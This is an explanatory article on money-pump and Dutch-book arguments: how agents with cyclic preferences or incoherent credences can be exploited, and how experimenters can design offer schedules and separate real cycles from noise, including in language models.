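# Money-pump and Dutch-book experiments: measuring whether an inconsistent agent can be exploited

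## What money pumps and Dutch books are, and three levels of evidence that an agent is exploitable

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that returns the agent to its starting point with less money. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probability estimates, that together lose money in every possible outcome. Philosophers and economists devised both as thought experiments to argue that certain patterns of preference or belief are irrational. Experimenters have since looked for these patterns in people, markets and, more recently, language models, and tried to find out how much money they would cost the agent. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among options or assigns probabilities, and the exploiter is the experimenter, program or firm that offers the trades or bets.

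### Trading in a circle

An agent that prefers A to B will take A when it can have either. Theories of rational choice usually require preferences to be transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity is one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent with a preference cycle violates transitivity because it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

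Cyclic preferences can arise for sensible reasons. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar to limit intake. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Majority voting can also produce a cycle, even when no individual voter's preferences are cyclic.

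Suppose an agent with such a cycle holds A, and an exploiter charges $1 a swap. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays $1 and takes C. It prefers B to C, so it pays another $1 and takes B. It prefers A to B, so it pays a third dollar and takes A. It now has A again but $3 less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the exploiter can repeat the three swaps. The agent considered each swap an improvement, and the loss appears only when one compares what it has at the end with what it had at the start.

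Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, published the first story of this kind and credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring it. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers each rank to the one just below it, because the prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers the assistant's post to the full professorship, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The department head lets him move from assistant to associate for $25, and from associate to full professor for another $25. Mr. S. would now rather be an assistant professor, and the head offers to arrange that for a fee too. Davidson and colleagues used the story mainly to show that these preferences leave Mr. S. no rational choice, since he prefers another job to whichever one he picks, rather than to show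 that he can be exploited. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to Edwards, Lindman and Phillips (1965), in *Emerging technologies for making decisions*, a chapter in a psychology collection.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to an event. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out a convention that links credences to prices. If a ticket pays $1 when it rains and nothing otherwise, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain values it at $0.60 and would buy or sell it at that price.

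In *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes a procedure for getting someone to say honestly how likely they think an event is. After the subject names a number q, the psychologist chooses a stake S, and the subject pays q times S in exchange for S if the event happens. The stake may be negative, which puts the subject on the other side of the bet. Since the subject doesn't know which side he will be on, he gains nothing by naming a q higher or lower than he really thinks. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had his students produce such numbers for football matches and invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best.

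An agent might have credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. By its own credences, $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. An exploiter sells it both tickets for $1.20. Only one will pay out, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the exploiter would instead buy both tickets from the agent for $0.80 and collect $1. By de Finetti's theorem, a set of credences is safe from every Dutch book exactly when it satisfies the laws of probability.

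The exploiter doesn't need to know whether it will rain to make a Dutch book. Someone who knew that it would rain could win money from an agent with coherent credences, but that would not be a Dutch book, because the agent would have won if the day had stayed dry. An agent that is safe from Dutch books can still be a bad forecaster. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. That forecaster will be wrong, but nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

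De Finetti and Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, reached the idea independently. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926 but died in 1930, a year before it was published. De Finetti had a full account by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. Ramsey wrote that a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning better". He said so only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to prove. The origin of the word "Dutch" is unclear. It was in print by 1955, when the mathematician R. Sherman Lehman attributed it to bookmakers, and Hájek regards the usual story about canny Dutch merchants as speculation.

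### Bets at one time and bets over time

A Dutch book is synchronic if all its bets can be placed at the same time, as the two rain tickets can. In a diachronic Dutch book, the exploiter places some bets now and others after the agent has learned something. A diachronic book can exploit an agent even if its credences obey the laws of probability every day, because the fault lies in how the agent changes its credences from one day to the next.

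In an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement of the same title, William Talbott describes an agent that is about to learn whether T is true. The agent has credence 0.2 in T and credence 0.5 in another proposition, S, conditional on T. It also knows that if it learns T, it will raise its credence in S to 0.6. The exploiter makes two bets at the start. It sells the agent, for $0.02, a ticket that pays $0.10 if T is true. It also buys from the agent, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, but this second bet is cancelled and the money returned if T is false. If T is true, the exploiter then sells the agent a $1 ticket on S at the new price of $0.60.

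| What happens | Bet on T | Conditional bet on S | Later bet on S | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T false | −$0.02 | void | none | −$0.02 |
| T true, S true | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| T true, S false | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

The exploit works because, whenever T is true, the agent sells a ticket for $0.50 and later pays $0.60 for an equivalent one. The small bet on T costs the agent two cents and pays ten cents if T is true, which offsets the loss on the tickets. The agent therefore loses two cents overall whether or not T is true.

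*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on such a loss for an agent that cannot lose more than it owns. Let D be the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any one event) between the agent's present forecast and the forecast it expects to hold after updating. The exploiter can guarantee itself at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth, which is about 9% when D is 0.1.

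Philosophers have found diachronic Dutch books less persuasive than synchronic ones as proofs of irrationality. Hájek reports David Christensen's comparison with a married couple. If a husband and wife hold different credences, an exploiter could make a book against the couple, yet neither of them is irrational. Christensen asks why one person's credences on Monday and Friday should be treated differently from the couple's. The passage of time also creates a practical problem for experimenters because it gives the agent a chance to refuse. Money pumps always have this weakness because their trades have to come one after another.

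### Three levels of evidence

Researchers who report that an agent is exploitable may have done very different things to find out.

The lowest level of evidence is a static violation, where an agent's separate answers together breach an axiom. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests transitivity this way. When a model chooses A over B and B over C, the test checks whether it also chooses A over C. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly checks whether a model's credences in an event and its complement add up to 1, whether a broader event ever gets a lower probability than a narrower one inside it, and whether two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. These tests involve no trades, and a count of violations doesn't measure the money at stake, because credences of 0.501 in an event and 0.501 in its complement fail the addition check just as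 0.6 and 0.6 do.

Computed extraction measures how much an exploiter would earn if the agent traded on its stated answers or past choices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) does this with shopping records. In two purchases from its worked example, a consumer spends 11 on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost 8. Later, at other prices, the same consumer spends 9 on the second basket when the first would have cost 7. The consumer chose the more expensive basket each time, which suggests a preference for each over the other. An exploiter who bought both baskets at their low prices, for 15, and sold them to the consumer at the high ones, for 20, would make 5. Andrews and Sarkar do the equivalent for credences. They asked 15 language models for probabilities of stock returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against those numbers.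 They state that no one can trade the predictions, so their "profits" measure incoherence rather than financial return.

Executed extraction requires the exploiter to make the offers and the agent to be free to refuse them. The result is money that changed hands, or at least tokens or points with some value to the agent. This is the only level at which a cautious agent can show its caution. It also has its own source of error, because an agent that accepts every offer will finish the three swaps with A and $3 less, whether or not its preferences form a cycle.

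### From a violation to a loss

Five things have to go right for the exploiter before a static violation becomes an executed extraction.

A money pump works only if the agent's preferences are strong enough that it will pay the fee for each swap. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so should be willing to give up something, however little, to get it. That is enough for a philosophical argument, but an experimenter has to pick an actual fee. If avoiding an extra lump is worth half a cent to the coffee drinker, they will refuse to pay $1 to trade three lumps for two, and the pump will stop even though their preferences are still cyclic. With bets, an agent can similarly avoid exploitation by buying at a lower price than it sells at. The convention that the two prices are equal is a simplification, and Gillies notes that stock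 dealers in practice quote different prices for buying and selling. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain that never pays more than $0.50 for either ticket spends at most $1 on the pair and cannot lose.

The preference must also last until the next offer. Davidson and colleagues noted that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each may come from a momentary ranking that is rational, and they would withdraw the charge of irrationality if he had simply changed his mind. They preferred to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with single choices as evidence for it. Block and Barnett (2012), in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, press the same point much harder and reject the money-pump argument altogether. Whether or not they are right, a cycle pieced together from answers given on three different days may not exist on any of those days.

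The agent must also act on the preference or credence when offered a real trade. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, the number a language model prints need not be a belief in any deeper sense, and it need not determine what the model does with money. People, too, will choose one bet while putting a higher price on another (psychologists call this preference reversal), so the answer to one kind of question is a poor guide to behaviour under a different one. Even sincere prices for single bets may not add up when the bets are combined. Hájek calls the assumption that they do the package principle. His example is a man who is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so placing the bet on Labour would spoil the bet on her mood.

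Foresight or memory may still protect the agent. An agent that foresees the whole sequence of swaps can decline to start, stop partway, or settle on a plan and keep to it. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, describes foresight as a common response to the argument, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains redesigned pumps meant to defeat it. An agent that remembers that it owned A two swaps ago, without having paid a fee, has a reason to refuse the third fee. One contributor to the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* complains that the underlying theory leaves out both foresight and memory, because it treats each decision in isolation from past and future ones.

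Exploitation also requires an exploiter who can find the sequence and finish it. Hájek observes that most people rightly assume there are no such exploiters in their neighbourhood. An exploiter could find the right bets by accident, but must be ready to take whichever side of each bet the book requires. Stopping early can leave the agent unexploited. After one swap, the agent has C and $1 less, which it prefers to what it had. A bookmaker who sells the rain ticket but finds no taker for the other has an ordinary gamble, which gains $0.60 if the day is dry and loses $0.40 if it rains. In Talbott's case, if T comes true and the agent refuses the last bet, the exploiter wins $0.42 or loses $0.58 depending on whether S is true.

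## Deciding which inconsistent agents can escape a pump

Whether an agent with cyclic preferences loses money depends on the schedule of offers and on how the agent makes decisions. The agent that paid $1 for each of three swaps chose myopically, judging each offer as if no others would follow. Foresight, planning and memory each protect an agent from some pumps, but philosophers have responded with pumps designed to exploit agents that rely on them. The schedule an experimenter chooses therefore determines which agents the experiment can exploit.

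The trees below are easier to follow if only one swap carries a fee. Let A− be A with the fee deducted. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the fee is small enough that it still prefers A− to B. It also prefers C to A−, since it prefers C to A and A− is just A with less money.

### Looking ahead

In the standard pump, a refusal ends the trading.

```
Offer 1: swap A for C?
├─ no  → ends with A
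└─ yes → Offer 2: swap C for B?
         ├─ no  → ends with C
         └─ yes → Offer 3: pay the fee and swap B for A?
                  ├─ no  → ends with B
                  └─ yes → ends with A−
```

An agent that knows this schedule can work backward from the last offer, a method called backward induction. At offer 3 it would take A−, which it prefers to B. Accepting offer 2 would therefore leave it with A−, and since it prefers C to A−, it would refuse. Accepting offer 1 would then leave it with C, which it prefers to A, so it accepts. The agent ends with C and avoids paying to get back the A it started with, although its preferences are still cyclic.

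Planning without this kind of prediction doesn't help. Gustafsson describes a naive chooser, which picks an attractive final outcome and starts on a plan to reach it without considering whether it will follow the plan through. Such an agent may aim for B, accept two swaps to get it, and then find that it prefers A− to B.

In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, modified the money pump so that it can exploit even an agent with foresight. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz, 2014) describes this version again. The exploiter makes exactly three offers, and if the agent refuses one, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage. The table shows the solution to a simplified version with a single fee, working backwards from the last offer.

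| Offer | Agent holds | Ends with, if it accepts | Ends with, if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B | A− | B | accept |
| Third | C | B | C | accept |
| Third | A | C | A | accept |
| Second | C | A− | B | accept |
| Second | A | B | C | accept |
| First | A | A− | B | accept |

The agent accepts all three offers and ends with A−, even though it foresees this loss from the start. It accepts the first offer because it expects that refusing would leave it with B, which it likes even less than A−. In the standard pump, refusing an offer protected the agent by ending the trading, but here trading continues after a refusal.

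The weak point is the fifth row. A backward reasoner never refuses the first offer, so it could hold A at the second offer only after making a mistake. Yet the calculation assumes that it would choose correctly from then on and trust itself to do so. Rabinowicz had argued that in such a short pump the agent could dismiss one lapse as an isolated error. Dougherty answers that a single lapse may shake an agent whose self-confidence was already weak. Small changes in these predictions also change the result. For example, the agent should refuse the first offer if it expects that after accepting it would blunder and end up with C, while refusing would still lead to B.

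*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the problem by putting the fee first. The agent holds A. The exploiter offers to take a fee and leave, which would give the agent A−. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the trading. At the last offer, the agent would accept because it prefers C to A. At the second, it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first, it is choosing between A− and B, and it prefers A−, so it pays the fee. Because a backward reasoner would accept each offer in this "upfront" pump and so end the trading, the argument needs the agent to trust itself only at points it could reach without having made a mistake.

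The loss can be very large. Suppose the agent would pay one cent extra for the option it prefers in each pair. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a schedule in which the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer. The exploiter makes only that offer because the agent accepts it, but he has to announce just over 100 million offers, since the price falls by only a cent from each one to the next.

Dougherty's "deluxe" pump doesn't rely on backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers three swaps in turn: an A and a fee for a C, a C for a B, and a B for an A. Each swap gives the agent an item it prefers to the one it gives up, whatever it does about the other two offers, so it doesn't need to predict its own later choices. If it accepts all three, it has one of each again and has lost the fee. The pump works only if the agent's preferences between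 single items stay the same however many it owns. Dougherty admits that it doesn't work on someone whose preferences are cyclic for one pint of ice cream but not for two. It also fails if accepting one swap makes the agent more likely to accept the next, because refusing the first might then prevent the rest. The design would suit goods like mugs or snacks, but not jobs.

An agent might try to protect itself through a stricter kind of foresight that Gustafsson calls self-regulation. It avoids any step that could lead to an outcome it would never pick from the full list, such as A−, since A is also on the list. To exploit such an agent, Gustafsson gives it a lottery ticket with equal chances of winning A, B or C. The agent can pay one fee now to be left alone. Otherwise, after the draw, the exploiter will offer to swap its prize for the item it prefers to that one, for two fees. The agent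 knows it will accept the swap whichever item it wins, which would leave it with an equal chance of each item, less two fees. It therefore pays one fee now to get the same chances for less. It could have kept the ticket and paid nothing by refusing the later swap, but it can't rely on itself to refuse.

*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) describes a related design in which the agent turns down money. The agent is offered swaps to options it likes less, from A to B, B to C and C back to A, with a small reward for completing the cycle. A refusal ends the trading. The agent would refuse the last swap because it prefers C to A plus the reward, so it would also refuse the second, and it therefore refuses the first, keeping A and missing the reward. An agent that accepts every swap would come out ahead, which makes this design a useful companion to an ordinary pump. However,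 a refusal is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because an agent with consistent preferences will also refuse if it doesn't look ahead or doesn't believe it will get the reward.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, accepted that these pumps take money but denied that they show the agent is irrational. As Rabinowicz reports the objection, an agent at the first offer can predict its later choices but cannot make them yet. Refusing every offer is not one of its options, so it hasn't passed over a better one. Levi called the loss a tax on having cyclic preferences, though someone measuring extraction would still count it. Rabinowicz replies that the same pump can be run on an agent that could settle the whole sequence in advance but in practice decides offer by offer.

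### Keeping to a plan

An agent that could commit in advance to a whole sequence of choices would be safe. In the upfront pump, it could resolve to refuse all three offers and keep A. The difficulty is that it would have to refuse the third offer even though it prefers C to A. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice, and Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might do it.

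On the simplest account, the agent follows the plan while preferring not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already reflects everything the agent cares about at that moment. The agent adopted the plan because it beat the alternatives available at the start, but it now faces different ones.

On another account, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so it no longer wants C more than A. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to escape, the money-pump argument has succeeded. He takes the same view of evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely, since people who revise their preferences to stop a loss have learned the argument's lesson. An experimenter can check whether an agent revised its preferences by asking for the pairwise preferences again after it stops trading. If the cycle is gone, the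 agent revised them, and otherwise something else stopped the trading.

A plan might instead bind the agent so that it can't deviate later, but the ability to bind oneself is an extra option that the original schedule didn't contain. An experimenter who adds this option can also charge for it, and if the price is high enough, the agent will prefer to remain unbound. Gustafsson makes the same point about an agent that can choose to revise its preferences.

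The agent might also value steadfastness for its own sake. Some writers treat this as a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson replies that anything the agent cares about belongs in its ordinary preferences, so an agent that values steadfastness would simply prefer "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having abandoned it". He sees no reason for an agent to care about a past decision once the reasons for making it have lapsed.

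The least demanding account requires the agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help an agent with a preference cycle, because that agent prefers to deviate at the last offer, but it can help agents that cannot rank their options.

These criticisms concern whether a resolute agent is rational. An agent that sticks to a plan against its own preference may be making a mistake by Gustafsson's standards, but an exploiter will get nothing from it. Rabinowicz draws a more limited lesson from pumps than Gustafsson does. He thinks pumps give an agent a reason to avoid cyclic preferences if it will make its decisions one at a time, as people often must because planning everything together is difficult and self-control runs out.

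Planning also requires the agent to choose an outcome from the whole list. It isn't obvious that an agent with cyclic preferences can do this, since for every option there is another it prefers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, uses an example from the philosopher John Broome to argue that it can. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. He thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome. Levy argues that even without such reasons, pairwise preferences need not dictate the choice from three. An experimenter can test whether an agent has a stable choice by offering A, B and C together several times before any trading. An agent that keeps choosing the same one has an outcome it could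 plan for, even if its pairwise answers form a cycle.

### Remembering what came before

An agent with no plan and no foresight can protect itself by remembering what it has held and never accepting an option it likes less than one of those. In the standard pump, it swaps A for C, which it prefers. It then refuses B, because it once had A and prefers A to B. It ends with C, as the backward reasoner did. If the exploiter offers B again, the agent refuses again. In the upfront pump, it refuses to pay for A, refuses B and accepts C at no charge.

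An agent could also be safe by never trading, so safety alone is a low standard. Economic theorists have formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and combined it with a requirement they call maximal opportunism. In 2001 they proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. So static violations of those conditions, however many, don't establish that any sequence of trades will extract money from an agent. Adding two further conditions to maximal opportunism does guarantee choices that fit a single ranking and obey the sure-thing principle (if two bets pay the same when some event occurs, the size of that shared payment shouldn't affect which bet the agent prefers).

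Gustafsson excludes rules of this kind by assuming that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. An agent holding B at the third offer of the standard pump can no longer have A for free. Under this assumption, its earlier chance to keep A is irrelevant, and he argues that an agent that prefers A− to B should pay.

The economist Mark Machina's best-known example suggests that history can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets it", and she needn't care about the past as such. That may be right, but an experimenter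 who records only who got the treat will still see a choice that depends on what happened earlier, and will have to decide whether to include fairness in the description of the prize.

A simple comparison can distinguish the two explanations. One group of agents starts with B and is offered A for the fee. Another group reaches B through the first two swaps and then gets the same offer. If the first group pays and the second refuses, the second group escapes the pump because of its trading history. If neither group pays, the fee is the more likely reason.

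### Preferences too weak to pay for

When an agent won't pay the fee, the usual response is to lower it. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* points out that the fee cannot be lowered indefinitely. An exploiter can charge less than the smallest unit of money by asking the agent to pay $1 with some small probability, but he needs a physical way to produce that probability, and he cannot complete enough coin tosses to make it arbitrarily small. An agent could therefore choose A over B every time, go round the cycle for free as often as anyone liked, and refuse every payment an exploiter could arrange.

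Gustafsson also uses a lottery in place of a fee when an agent cares only about discrete things. The exploiter then wins money only some of the time but never risks any of his own. A commenter on the forum post suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of paying $1 would be small enough for practical purposes. The post's author replied that only the agent can decide what it would accept. Even if the agent accepted, the exploiter would need a billion swaps to earn an expected dollar.

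According to the post, such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C, but offering each swap free in both directions could tell them apart. The agent with weak preferences will always trade around the cycle in the same direction, while an indifferent agent has no reason to. An experiment that starts with free swaps and then raises the price can therefore detect a real cycle even if an exploiter could gain nothing from it, and can also find the price at which trading stops.

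### Options the agent cannot rank

Completeness, another axiom of expected utility theory, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who can't compare an apple with an orange. Indifference and inability to compare look the same until the experimenter improves one option slightly. Adding a cent to the apple will make an indifferent person choose it, but someone with what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap may still be unable to say which they prefer.

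A gap seems to allow a two-step pump. The agent starts with an apple, and the exploiter offers an orange for it. If the agent accepts, the exploiter offers the apple back for the orange and a cent. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and pay a cent to get its own apple back. But it might also refuse the second swap, and then the exploiter has only traded an orange for an apple. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and doubts that it would make money.

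A dominated strategy leaves an agent worse off in some respect than an available alternative and better off in none. The theorems that people sometimes cite to show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow such a strategy don't prove it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but it isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch-book theorems are about sure losses, but they restrict an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Critics have replied that one can easily prove that an agent has no preference cycles if it names a price for every swap and can't be pumped. That is true, but the proof covers only agents without gaps in their preferences, because an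 agent with gaps can't name a price for every swap.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down. This rule is much like the one that protected the agent with a memory. After swapping the apple for the orange, the agent won't accept the apple minus a cent, because that is worse than the apple it gave up. When the agent with a memory had cyclic preferences, its rule made it refuse B while holding C, even though it preferred B. An agent with gaps doesn't face this conflict if its strict preferences are transitive. In the apple case, it has no preference between the orange and the apple minus a cent, so the rule doesn't override a preference.

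The original defence of this rule assumed that the agent knows which offers are coming, and critics asked what happens when it doesn't. The rule still works in an ordinary swap experiment, where the agent can always keep what it has. Suppose the agent holds Y, which is no worse than anything it has turned down, and it unexpectedly receives an offer of Z, which it prefers to Y. If some earlier option X were better than Z, then X would also be better than Y, which contradicts the assumption about Y. So the rule never forbids a swap the agent wants, and the agent doesn't need to know what comes next. Foresight does matter if the exploiter can stop the agent from keeping what it has. An agent that gives up the apple and must then choose between two bruised apples will end up worse off whatever rule it follows.

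This result depends on transitivity. One critic imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. It trades A for C, pays a penny to get B, and pays another to get A back. If it knew about the later offers in advance, it would foresee this and keep A. If it didn't, the rule would stop it from taking B, because B is worse than the A it gave up. It would then have to keep C even though it prefers B.

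Another reply is that an agent that follows the rule has in effect completed its preferences, because after choosing the orange it behaves as if the orange were at least as good as the apple. An outside observer may find it hard to see any difference, which is a reason to test for gaps in preferences by improving one option at the start, before the agent has made any choices. Gustafsson also has a stronger pump for completeness, which relies on agents avoiding situations in which they might later make themselves worse off. He acknowledges that the modest form of resolute choice would block this pump if rationality required agents to choose that way. He denies that it does, arguing that an agent with no preference for keeping to its plan does nothing irrational by departing from it.

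### Unclear odds

Some agents have complete and transitive preferences but still depart from expected utility theory because they dislike bets with unknown odds. Given a fair coin and an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, an ambiguity-averse agent would rather have $100 on heads than on red, and $100 on tails than on black. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show how to pump such an agent.

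Suppose an agent prefers a ticket on heads to one on red, and a ticket on tails to one on black. It is about to learn whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. If they match, tickets on heads and red pay the same, as do tickets on tails and black, so the agent no longer has either preference. If they don't match, red pays exactly when tails does, and black pays exactly when heads does. The agent then either likes tails at least as much as heads, and so likes red at least as much as heads, or prefers heads to tails, and so prefers black to tails. Either way, there is a pair of tickets for which its initial preference will disappear or reverse whatever it learns.

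Suppose the pair is heads and red. The exploiter starts the agent with the heads ticket and a small penalty attached. The agent can pay a little more to keep this ticket and end the trading. Otherwise it will learn whether the coin and the ball match, and the exploiter will then offer to swap its ticket for the red one without the penalty. The agent knows it will accept whether or not they match, because by then it will like red at least as much as heads and the swap will remove the penalty. But today it prefers the heads ticket to the red one, even with the penalty and the extra payment. So it pays to avoid the information and the offer, although it could have kept its ticket at no extra cost by refusing both the payment and the swap.

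Unlike earlier arguments of this type, this one doesn't require the agent to trust itself after an irrational choice. It still uses the upfront pump's restricted form of backward induction, because the agent has to predict what it will do at points it can reach by choosing rationally. Elga and Gustafsson have a different schedule for agents that don't look ahead. Such an agent starts with the red ticket and a small bonus, swaps them for the heads ticket with a small penalty, and after the news swaps back to the red ticket without the bonus.

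### When consistent agents lose too

Elga and Gustafsson note that being vulnerable to a money pump can count against an agent only if agents with acceptable preferences escape. Some infinite series of offers seem to catch even an agent that obeys expected utility theory. For example, an exploiter offers the agent a little money, then a little more, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and make a payment as well. Each offer improves on the last, so it seems the agent should accept them all, which would leave it with a loss.

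Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight cannot be required to accept every offer. If it were, it would foresee at the first offer that accepting loses money and refusing loses nothing, so it should refuse, which contradicts the assumption. A more cautious form of backward induction shows that accepting every offer isn't even permitted. It is harder to say what the agent should do instead. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because when the agent gets there it will want to continue. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that it should refuse at the start and keep what it has. He also considers letting it refuse each offer with a small fixed probability, which makes it practically certain to stop eventually.

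An agent that walks away at the start gives up free money. Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain doesn't prove an agent irrational, but paying for something it could have kept for free does. By that standard, the agent in Rabinowicz's centipede has missed a gain but has not been exploited, so experimenters should record missed rewards separately from money extracted.

Real experiments avoid the infinite case because they have a last round. An agent that knows which round is last can accept every earlier offer, refuse the final one and keep its winnings. But if the experimenter conceals the final demand for repayment, even a perfectly consistent agent may accept every offer and lose.

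### Matching the schedule to the agent

The table shows what four agents with the same preference cycle end up with when they know the schedule and start with A. The pump succeeds only if the agent ends up with A−.

| How the agent decides | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer alone | A− | A− | C |
| Reasons backwards | C | A− | A− |
| Keeps to a plan of refusing everything | A | A | A |
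| Refuses anything worse than what it has held | C | C | C |

The standard and upfront pumps exploit opposite kinds of agent. A myopic agent won't pay to keep what it already owns, and in the upfront pump it ends with C for free. An experimenter who used only one of the pumps could easily mistake a difference in reasoning for a difference in preferences.

Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole schedule of offers in advance, because losing to someone with more information isn't a sign of irrationality. An experimenter who wants to test the preferences should therefore announce the offers. An experimenter who wants to know how much a firm could extract from customers who don't foresee the next offer should keep the offers secret and describe the result as the exploitation of uninformed agents. Running the standard pump both ways shows how much foresight protects the agent. In the upfront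 pump, the offers have to be announced, because the threat of later offers is the agent's only reason to pay. If agents pay just as often when they don't know of any later offers, a preference cycle doesn't explain the payments.

An agent that can see its past trades can use them to protect itself from a pump. A language model questioned in separate conversations has no record of its trades unless the experimenter supplies one. The money extracted without that record measures what the preferences would cost an agent with no memory, which may be much more than the same model would lose if it could see the trades.

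One circuit of three offers is enough for a pump. Rabinowicz proved that his repeated-offers pump works with any number of options and rounds, provided the accumulated fees never become large enough to reverse a preference. With a $1 fee on every swap, ten circuits work only if the agent's preferences stay the same after $30 of losses. More circuits also give the agent more chances to notice the pattern, and make it less plausible to assume that it would still trust itself after several mistakes. But a few random choices could also complete a single circuit, so one circuit isn't enough to show that the agent's preferences form a stable cycle. The experimenter can repeat the three-offer schedule with fresh items, so that the fees don't build up on the same goods, and report the first circuit separately from the later ones.

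## Telling a real preference cycle from noise

An agent's answers can form a cycle even when its preferences don't. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A, B and C and settles each pair by tossing a coin. The three tosses can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these produce cycles, one in which the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and one in which it makes the opposite choices. An experimenter who puts one such triad to 100 indifferent people should therefore expect about 25 cycles.

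Few people are indifferent between all options, but most sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice again. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment in which people could accept or refuse a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning a prize and a one-third chance of losing five cents. Each person faced the same gamble up to 14 times. One of them never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents, but for prizes in between he accepted only some of the time.

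Economists model this behaviour with a random-utility chooser, an agent whose values for the options fluctuate and which picks the option it values most at that moment. How much an exploiter can take from such an agent depends mainly on how long the values last before they change.

### Values that change at every choice

Suppose the agent draws new values each time it chooses. A, B and C are worth the same on average, and the difference between any two items' values follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal) with scale s, measured in dollars. The agent will pay a fee c for a swap whenever the new item's value exceeds the old one's by more than c, which happens with probability 1/(1 + exp(c/s)). It therefore takes half of free swaps, 27% of those with a fee of s, and fewer than 1% of those with a fee of 5s.

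The exploiter's expected take per offer is c/(1 + exp(c/s)), which is small when the fee c is either tiny or so large that the agent almost always refuses. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(c/s) × (c/s − 1) = 1, so the best fee is about 1.28s. The agent then accepts about 22% of offers, and the exploiter earns about 0.28s per offer. If s is $1 and the exploiter repeats each offer until the agent accepts, a full circuit from A to C to B and back to A takes about 14 offers on average and earns $3.84.

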